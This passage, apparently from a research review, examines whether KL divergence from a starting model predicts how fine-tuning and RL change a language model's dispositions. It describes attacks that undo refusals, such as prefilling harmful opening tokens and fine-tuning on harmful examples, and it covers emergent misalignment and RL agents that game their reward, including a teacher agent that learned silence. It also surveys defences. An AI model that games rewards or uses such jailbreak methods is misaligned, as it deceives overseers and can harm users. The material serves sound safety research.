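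Limits on KL during training usually apply to the average, so they have the same weakness. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) deliberately uses an average limit so that later fine-tuning can change responses a lot on prompts relevant to the new task. But an average limit does little to protect a disposition that matters mainly on rare prompts, such as how a model responds to a user in a crisis.

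As with forgetting, KL measured on one set of prompts does not limit how much behaviour can change on others, so any link between KL and behaviour there must come from how networks generalise. In *SAVeR²* (2026), KL from the base model after safety training was high throughout the responses to safety prompts but very low on general prompts, so measuring only the general prompts would have missed most of the change.

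### Changes in the first few tokens

KL can also be concentrated in part of a response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) explains that KL over a whole response is the sum of the expected KL at each token, so the total doesn't show which tokens changed. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that in safety-trained models the change is mostly at the beginning of the response.

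"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" measures the KL between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

A refusal's opening words largely determine whether the rest of the response is harmful. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin its responses with a refusal.

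Forcing the start of a chat model's answer can undo its refusal. When Qi and colleagues made the model begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. An ordinary KL measurement can miss this weakness because it averages over text that one of the two models writes. A forced opening that neither model ever writes is in effect a prompt outside the measured set. If further training changes how the model continues after such an opening, that change adds nothing to KL in either direction.

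Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The KL from the chat model was again largest at the first few tokens. By the data-processing inequality, the rise in harmful responses implies a reverse KL of at least 3.3 nats on the harmful prompts. Spread over 325 tokens, the length of one refusal they quote, that minimum is only 0.01 nats per token. The actual KL was probably higher, but a developer looking at per-token averages could easily overlook a change near the minimum.

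Qi and colleagues then changed the SFT loss to restrain changes strongly in the first five tokens and only weakly in the rest. The same kind of attack raised the harmful rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary SFT. Fine-tuning on harmless data, in this case summaries of conversations, raised the harmful rate to 23.4% with ordinary SFT and 3.2% with the restraint, although the model learned to summarise almost equally well in both cases. The restraint probably reduced total KL too, so this comparison doesn't show whether the position of the change or its size accounts for the lower harmful rates.

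In another experiment, they trained the chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful opening leads into a refusal. This increased its KL from the base model at later tokens, and the success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Here a larger KL went with safer behaviour, so a developer can't tell from the value alone whether a disposition has improved or deteriorated.

Later work suggests that how much the change is concentrated at the beginning of a response depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares DPO in stages with standard DPO on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but its method spreads the change over a passage in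 which the model assesses the request before deciding how to respond.

There is less agreement about the cause. Qi and colleagues point to the training examples, since people don't naturally write answers that begin harmfully and then refuse. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients under SFT, RL from human feedback and DPO alike. A model may also continue a harmful answer while still recognising that it is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the tokens that normally introduce the model's turn and inserts them partway through a response. It finds that the internal signal of harmfulness at those tokens becomes clearer as the response goes on. KL between outputs doesn't measure this recognition.

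### Staying close to an imperfect imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question whether staying close to the starting model is reassuring when that model is only an imitation of people the developer trusts.

Suppose the starting model was trained to imitate trusted people who never take a certain harmful action. The model gives that action a probability of 1% and otherwise matches them, so the KL of the people's behaviour from the model is about 0.01 nats. If RL leaves the model unchanged, the reverse KL of the trained model from the starting model is zero, but the KL of the trained model from the people is infinite. The trained model and the people can therefore each have a small KL from the starting model without being close to each other.

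Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the people behave, with more weight on those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event happens and reward-seeking behaviour afterwards. If the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, it gets at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both hypotheses make the same predictions up to that point.

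When the event happens, RL can therefore switch the policy to near-optimal pursuit of reward at a reverse KL of at most Δ · log 2 nats, which is 13.9 nats for an extra 20 bits. The switch adds this KL only once, however long the policy continues the new behaviour. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

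One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model not trained to follow instructions. An RL agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a small classifier. Its total reverse KL from Mixtral could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats, over a 256-token conversation.

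With 20 nats of KL, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few empty replies, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. As the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred Mixtral's own teaching to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

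Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total KL, not KL per token. Making an event certain when it had a probability of about one in 22,000 takes 10 nats. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from the people who produced the training data than from Mixtral.

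The experiment supports the claim that RL can push an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't test the more alarming claim that the simplest high-reward behaviour would be dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's models are too weak for a direct test. Their premise that leading models all train with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model is too strong. Lambert notes that the reference model is most often instruction-tuned, and many of the RL runs described earlier had no KL penalty.

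Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL to total variation as a constraint, because a policy with finite reverse KL gives zero probability to anything the reference model gives zero probability. They propose replacing the imitator with a "pessimistic" one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. A policy that stayed close to this imitator would be guaranteed to stay close to the trusted people, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

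Commenters on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also objected that an AI that cures malaria might have to take steps no person would think of, so constraining it to human-like behaviour could block good results along with bad ones. Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, and suggested applying KL to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between summaries is never larger than the KL between full texts, so a limit on summaries would add protection only if it were tighter than the limit on the text.

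### How likely the worst case is

These limits describe the worst case, in which the whole change goes into one behaviour. Usually nothing in training favours such a concentrated change. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the ideal result of KL-penalised RL as the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probability, so a behaviour becomes more common only if it tends to occur in better-rewarded responses.

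Suppose a model solves half of its mathematics problems and flatters the user in 2% of its correct answers and 1% of its wrong ones. If training removes the wrong answers and changes nothing else, flattery rises from 1.5% to 2%. The reverse KL is 0.69 nats, and the data-processing inequality allows flattery to rise as high as 31% at that KL. Removing the wrong answers could at most have doubled the flattery rate to 3%, and only if all the flattery had been in the correct answers.

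Best-of-n sampling also stays far below the limit. Best-of-16 has a reverse KL of up to 1.84 nats and, by a formula in Mroueh, a forward KL of up to 12.2. A reverse KL of 1.84 nats would allow a behaviour's rate to rise from 0.1% to 36%. But best-of-16 can select a behaviour only if it appears in at least one of the 16 samples, so the rate can reach only 1.6%, even when the reward always favours the behaviour.

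Unlike the ideal reweighting, real RL can shift probability between answers that earn the same reward. In the four-answer example, following the exact policy gradient raised A's share of the correct answers from 80% to 98.5%, although A and B earned the same reward. A habit, harmless or harmful, could spread in the same way if it happened to accompany the model's most common correct answers.

Limiting KL protects least against an unwanted behaviour when the reward favours that behaviour. Suppose a reward model scores flattering responses 0.35 higher than other responses and makes no other distinction. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e^7, or about 1,100. If 0.1% of the starting model's responses were flattering, 52% now are. The relative probabilities within the flattering and non-flattering groups don't change, so all of the KL comes from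 the rise in flattery, which is the largest rise that the data-processing inequality allows for that KL.

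## Evidence on dispositional drift

A direct test of whether KL predicts dispositional drift would fit changes in a behaviour against KL across many RL runs. None of the studies below does this. Most compare training methods or datasets without reporting KL, so they provide only indirect evidence.

### KL on prompts that test behaviour

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares instruction-tuned models with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers had built the reasoning models in three ways: SFT on examples of reasoning, RL with GRPO, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. Kini and colleagues estimated reverse KL from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for one 1.5-billion-parameter model per method, using prompts that test behaviour.

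The table sets those KL values, in nats, beside the change in behaviour from the instruction-tuned models, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | GRPO KL | GRPO change | Distillation KL | Distillation change | SFT KL | SFT change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 345.7 | +13.7 | 357.4 | +2.6 | 474.2 | +24.2 |
| Toxicity, instructions forbidding it | 324.9 | +7.4 | 330.1 | +0.3 | 465.2 | +27.4 |
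| Refusing ordinary ethics questions | 19.3 | +15.3 | 26.6 | +31.5 | 409.6 | +82.2 |
| Refusing questions about events after training | 8.5 | −7.9 | 12.3 | −16.4 | 294.3 | +52.9 |

SFT has the largest KL and the largest change in every row, which agrees with the KL account. The comparison between GRPO and distillation fits that account less well. On the toxicity prompts, distillation has a slightly larger KL, but toxicity rose five times as much under GRPO with neutral instructions. In the last row, SFT made models refuse more often and the other two methods made them refuse less often, a difference in direction that the KL values don't show.

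The stereotyping results fit the KL account worst. With neutral instructions, the share of responses that endorsed a stereotype rose by 9.5 points under GRPO and 5.6 under distillation, and fell by half a point under SFT. Kini and colleagues don't give KL for the stereotyping prompts, but on every set of prompts they did measure, KL was highest under SFT, lower under distillation and lowest under GRPO.

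This evidence is weak in either direction. The behaviour figures are averages over several models per method, while each KL value comes from one small model. The GRPO model, DeepScaleR, also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because its developers trained it from the same distilled DeepSeek model that appears in the distillation columns. Its KL from the Qwen model therefore reflects both distillation and RL, which probably explains why the two sets of KL values are so similar.

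Reasoning models also write much longer responses, which inflates these KL values. For GRPO, the KL values on toxicity come to only about 0.35 nats per token over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The toxicity scores cover only the final answer, which may have changed far less than the reasoning. Kini and colleagues describe their KL analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

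RL with verifiable rewards uses a program to score the model's outputs, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct. These rewards don't measure refusal or honesty, so any change in either is a side effect.

Chen and colleagues found near-zero average losses under RL, but only two of the five tasks in each average test safety, so refusals could have declined without much change in the average. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gained an average of 0.2 points after GRPO on general knowledge, which would also happen if both safety scores had fallen by 6 points and the other three had risen by 4.3.

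*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful answers separately. The table shows how often a classifier judged answers harmful for four 32-billion-parameter models: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a version Cho and colleagues trained on mathematics with GRPO, and two versions other developers trained by SFT on reasoning examples.

| Harmful requests (number) | Starting model (%) | GRPO (%) | OpenThinker, SFT (%) | s1.1, SFT (%) |
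|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, mixed (1,000) | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| Hate speech (178) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 20.2 |
| Controversial topics (40) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |
| Physical safety (100) | 16.0 | 14.0 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| Other harmful questions (100) | 10.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 | 45.0 |

SFT did much more damage than RL, but the two methods also used different training data. Cho and colleagues' conclusion that RL with verifiable rewards maintains safety is too strong. On BeaverTails, the only large test set, RL raised the harmful rate by 5.8 points, almost four times the standard error of the difference.

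Their conclusion is based on an average over all their RL models, in which the harmful rate fell by 3.2 points. That average includes models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests before RL and 38.0% in one RL version. Improvements in a model with little safety training to lose can hide losses in a model that had more. The high p-values they report also come from a test for increased harm, and they don't show that there was no increase.

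In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a better test for stability and a wider range of behaviours. They trained four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or programming, using SFT and GRPO. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, flattery, bias and willingness to accept shutdown, and counted a behaviour as unchanged only if the data ruled out a shift of more than 5 points in either direction.

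Across the 60 combinations of model and behaviour, the average absolute change was 4.96 points after SFT and 1.53 after GRPO. SFT clearly shifted 18 combinations, while GRPO clearly shifted three, all in Llama 3.1 8B. After GRPO, that model resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it invented answers to more questions about things that don't exist. After SFT, 28 combinations moved in the desirable direction and 30 in the undesirable one. Knowing the training method therefore helped predict roughly how much behaviour would change, but was almost no help in predicting whether the change would be desirable.

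These results agree with the KL account if the SFT models also moved further from their starting points, which seems likely given the forgetting experiments. One observation by Elcock and colleagues fits less well. During SFT, flattery got worse early on and then partly recovered, while the model's internal activations kept moving away from the starting model's. If KL also kept rising, flattery was moving back toward its starting level as KL grew.

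### Why an unrelated reward can leave refusals alone

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of when RL preserves safety. It starts from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the starting model's responses by w = exp(g/β), where g is the probability of success and β is the penalty coefficient. Let s be the probability that a response is safe. For a given prompt,

change in safety rate = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

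with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's responses. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the safety rate doesn't change, however large the KL is. If the successful responses tend to be the unsafe ones, the safety rate falls.

The theory guarantees little when safety and success are related. Cho and colleagues prove that the change in the safety rate is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. They set β to 0.0001 for 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model, so small that the ideal policy gives almost only correct answers. For a problem the starting model solves 80% of the time, that policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 0.25 and a reverse KL of only 0.22 nats, but the bound allows the safety rate to change by 50 points. For a problem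 it solves half the time, the bound allows any change.

The theory also treats each prompt separately. A mathematics reward gives no credit for any answer to a request for bomb-making instructions, so the ideal policy answers that request exactly as the starting model does. Real networks share their weights across prompts, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others, and the theory leaves this out.

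### Good and bad answers to the same kind of question

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, it suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question about life. They called this emergent misalignment. According to the abstract of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a survey of experts had failed to predict it.

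The obvious control is to train the same model in the same way on good answers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using SFT, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Each of their four datasets has 6,000 good answers and 6,000 subtly harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini then judged the trained models' answers to 24 open-ended prompts (eight general questions in three formats). The starting model gave misaligned answers 0.08% of the time.

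| Training data | Misaligned general answers after good data (%) | Misaligned general answers after bad data (%) | Bad answers within the trained subject after bad data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3 | 4.0 | 51.6 |
| Legal advice | 0.3 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| Medical advice | 0.0 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| Security advice | 0.1 | 26.3 | 16.8 |

Both conditions used the same amount of training, so general degradation from fine-tuning can't explain the difference. Something about the bad answers made the model misbehave more widely. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gaps for the three kinds of advice are too large to be noise.

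The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from the effect of distance from the starting model. The starting model rarely gives bad medical advice, so learning to give it requires a large change. A rise in bad advice from 0.23% to 51.7% on medical questions implies a reverse KL of at least 2.5 nats on those questions. Learning from good answers sets no such minimum, because the starting model already gives good advice. A larger KL could therefore explain why bad data cause more drift.

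A harmless task that requires an equally large change would be a better control, and Kaczér and colleagues trained models on two such tasks. One redefines the arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The other asks questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. SFT raised accuracy from about zero to 30–38% on the redefined operators and 42% on the Faroese questions. If those models still answer the general questions normally, a large KL on the new task is not enough to cause emergent misalignment.

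### Reward hacking

Emergent misalignment also occurs in RL, where the model writes its own training responses. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in November 2025 in models that learned to exploit flaws in the reward during production RL runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple open-source environment, with four or five runs per setting. Models that learned to hack the reward became more misaligned on other tests, while models trained in robust environments, designed to prevent hacking from raising the reward, became less misaligned.

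This result shows a limit to how well on-policy data can protect dispositions. RL runs on flawed and sound environments both train on the model's own samples, but they reward different behavior. The flawed run might also end with a larger KL divergence from the starting model, particularly if that model seldom cheats, so the experiment doesn't settle whether this divergence contributes to the drift.

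Inoculation prompting also reduced misalignment. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, and they remove it afterwards. Either the meaning of the data or the distance from the starting model could explain the result. The model still learns to cheat, which suggests that meaning matters more, but the instruction also shortens the distance. Suppose the starting model cheats 1% of the time without the instruction and 30% of the time with it. Learning to cheat every time then requires a reverse KL of at least 4.6 nats without the instruction and 1.2 nats with it.

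A second defence in the same paper failed. It trained models on synthetic documents before RL to give them a belief meant to stop the misalignment from spreading. Behavioural tests suggested that the models had adopted the belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned.

### What a KL penalty prevents, and what it costs

If KL mediates drift, penalising it during training should reduce drift. Elcock and colleagues added a reverse-KL penalty to SFT of two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming. The average absolute change across their behavioural measures was 4.7 points without the penalty, 4.3 with a coefficient of 0.05, 3.8 with 0.1 and 2.3 with 0.5. Of the 112 measures, the number that clearly shifted fell from 32 to 13.

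This comparison is some of the best evidence that limiting KL limits dispositional drift, because the task stayed the same while the penalty varied. The penalty reduced desirable changes as well as undesirable ones, and models trained with it still drifted more than those trained with GRPO. A strong penalty can also slow learning, so drift may have fallen partly because the models learned less of the new task.

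Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty against a much stronger pressure, SFT on their harmful datasets. They calculated KL at each token of the training responses, set the penalty's coefficient to 0.1, and compared the penalty with several other defences. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned general answers (%) | Incoherent general answers (%) | Bad answers within the trained subject (%) |
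|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on changes in activations | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Steering with a persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random safe examples added | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected safe examples added | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the emergent misalignment and nearly all the incoherence. It also roughly halved how often the model gave the bad answers it was trained on. This suggests that the penalty works partly by preventing the model from learning, which may be welcome when the training is harmful.

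The harmless tasks show more clearly that the penalty hinders learning. With the penalty, accuracy on all three sets of redefined operators stayed at or near zero, whereas ordinary SFT reached at least 30% on each. On the Faroese questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 41.6% to 44.6%. In a small RL experiment on grade-school mathematics, GRPO reached 90.7% without a penalty and 87.7% with one.

A coefficient of 0.1 seems too small to block learning completely. If the starting model gives the right token a probability of one in a million, and the loss and a reverse-KL penalty are both averaged over tokens, minimizing the combined objective still gives that token a probability of about 69%. The failure on the redefined operators might therefore reflect how the training code scaled the penalty, or a run that ended too soon. It doesn't establish that every KL penalty would impair learning as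 much.

The most informative defence for the KL account is mixing selected safe examples into the training data. From a general set of harmless requests and answers, Kaczér and colleagues picked the answers to which models with emergent misalignment assigned much lower probability than the original model did. They removed refusals and mixed the rest into the training data at 5%. On the medical dataset, the model's misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.8% to 1.5%, but it still gave bad medical advice 52.4% of the time, about the same as without the extra examples.

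Both models had learned the new task equally well, and their bad medical advice implies a reverse KL of at least about 2.5 nats for each. Their actual KL on medical questions could still differ, but it would have to differ a lot to explain a thirteenfold gap in misalignment. KL on the new task therefore looks like a poor guide to this kind of drift. KL on the general questions would have been a better guide, since a rise in misalignment from 0.08% to 19.8% requires at least 0.9 nats on those questions.

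*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the Alignment Forum, describes training models on bad medical advice with a KL penalty that preserves their behaviour in other subjects. The resulting models give bad medical advice but answer general questions normally. A KL penalty on other prompts therefore limits how far the trained behaviour spreads, whereas a penalty on the training text limits how much of that behaviour the model learns in the first place.

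According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the narrow solution is also fragile, because misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues also found that a model needs smaller weight changes to become broadly misaligned than to give bad advice only in medicine. A rule that keeps the weights as close as possible to their starting values could therefore favour a broadly misaligned model.

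### Predicting drift from data and activations

KL divergence can be measured only after training has changed the model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried to forecast misalignment from the starting model alone. They averaged its internal activations on the training prompts and measured how far its activations on each of 822 test prompts were from that average. They then trained the model on harmful data and scored how malicious its answers had become.

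Test prompts close to the training data produced the most malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, the average Spearman correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the maliciousness of the answer was −0.73. (Spearman correlation compares rankings, so −1 would mean that maliciousness always fell as distance increased.) Before the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07.

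These correlations overstate how well the method predicts single prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the best network layer. The ranking of prompts is probably real, since they found the pattern at many layers.

A more basic limitation is that distance from the training prompts doesn't take the training answers into account. A dataset of good medical advice can have the same questions as a dataset of bad advice. The method would then rank the test prompts identically for both, even though good medical data produced no misaligned answers in the experiment by Kaczér and colleagues. The method can forecast where misconduct will spread if a developer already knows that the training answers are bad.

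The form of the training data also affects how much misalignment it causes. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code without changing its content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average, which fits their theory because the test questions resemble requests for advice. KL measured on the training prompts wouldn't capture how similar those prompts are to the ones where a developer worries about misconduct.

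Persona vectors can show which trait is changing, which KL divergence does not measure. To build one for malice, researchers ask a model the same questions under an "evil" instruction and a helpful one, then subtract the average activations to get a direction inside the network that represents the trait. Before training, they can forecast a change in that trait by checking whether the training answers lie further along this direction than the model's own answers do. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a small set of internal features in GPT-4o that could account for emergent misalignment and could be used to increase or reduce it.

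Li and colleagues dispute the idea that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. When they gave a model an evil instruction instead of harmful training, how malicious its responses were was unrelated to the prompt's distance from the training data. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several trained models. In one family of models, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

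That is good evidence against a single direction that explains every case. It is weaker evidence against persona vectors as a practical tool, because those come from the starting model. In their defence experiments, Kaczér and colleagues added the evil vector during training so that the weights would shift less towards malice, and this reduced misalignment on all four datasets, including code. But in RL on harmless mathematics, the same method reduced accuracy from 66% to 38% at the strength used in the SFT experiments.

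Elcock and colleagues instead track concepts during training. For each concept, they compare activations on examples with and without a behaviour, such as power-seeking, and measure the distance between the two groups as a ratio to that distance in the starting model. Across trained checkpoints, the absolute correlation between this ratio and the change in behaviour ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. The correlation was positive for refusal and negative for flattery, so a developer would have to calibrate each measure against behaviour before using it to tell improvement from decline. The checkpoints also come from both SFT and RL runs, and mixing the two can raise a correlation, as described earlier for forgetting.

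| Measure | When it is available | Size of change | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL on the new task | During or after training | Untested for dispositions | No |
| KL on prompts that test a behaviour | During or after training | Upper limit only | No |
| Distance from the training prompts | Before training | Which prompts change most | No |
| Persona vector applied to training answers | Before SFT | Yes, for one trait | Yes, for one trait |
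| Separation of a concept in activations | During or after training | Yes, once calibrated | Yes, once calibrated |

Forecasts based on training answers are difficult in RL because the answers don't exist until the run is under way. The covariance formula from Cho and colleagues suggests a partial substitute. A developer could sample answers from the starting model, score them with the planned reward, and check which behaviours are more common among the high-scoring ones. For the earlier example of a model that flatters more often in its correct answers, the formula gives the same rise in flattery, from 1.5% to 2%. The calculation gives the size and direction of a change, but only for behaviours the developer thinks to check, and only on the prompts used in training. It can also miss a way of cheating that is too rare to appear in the sample.
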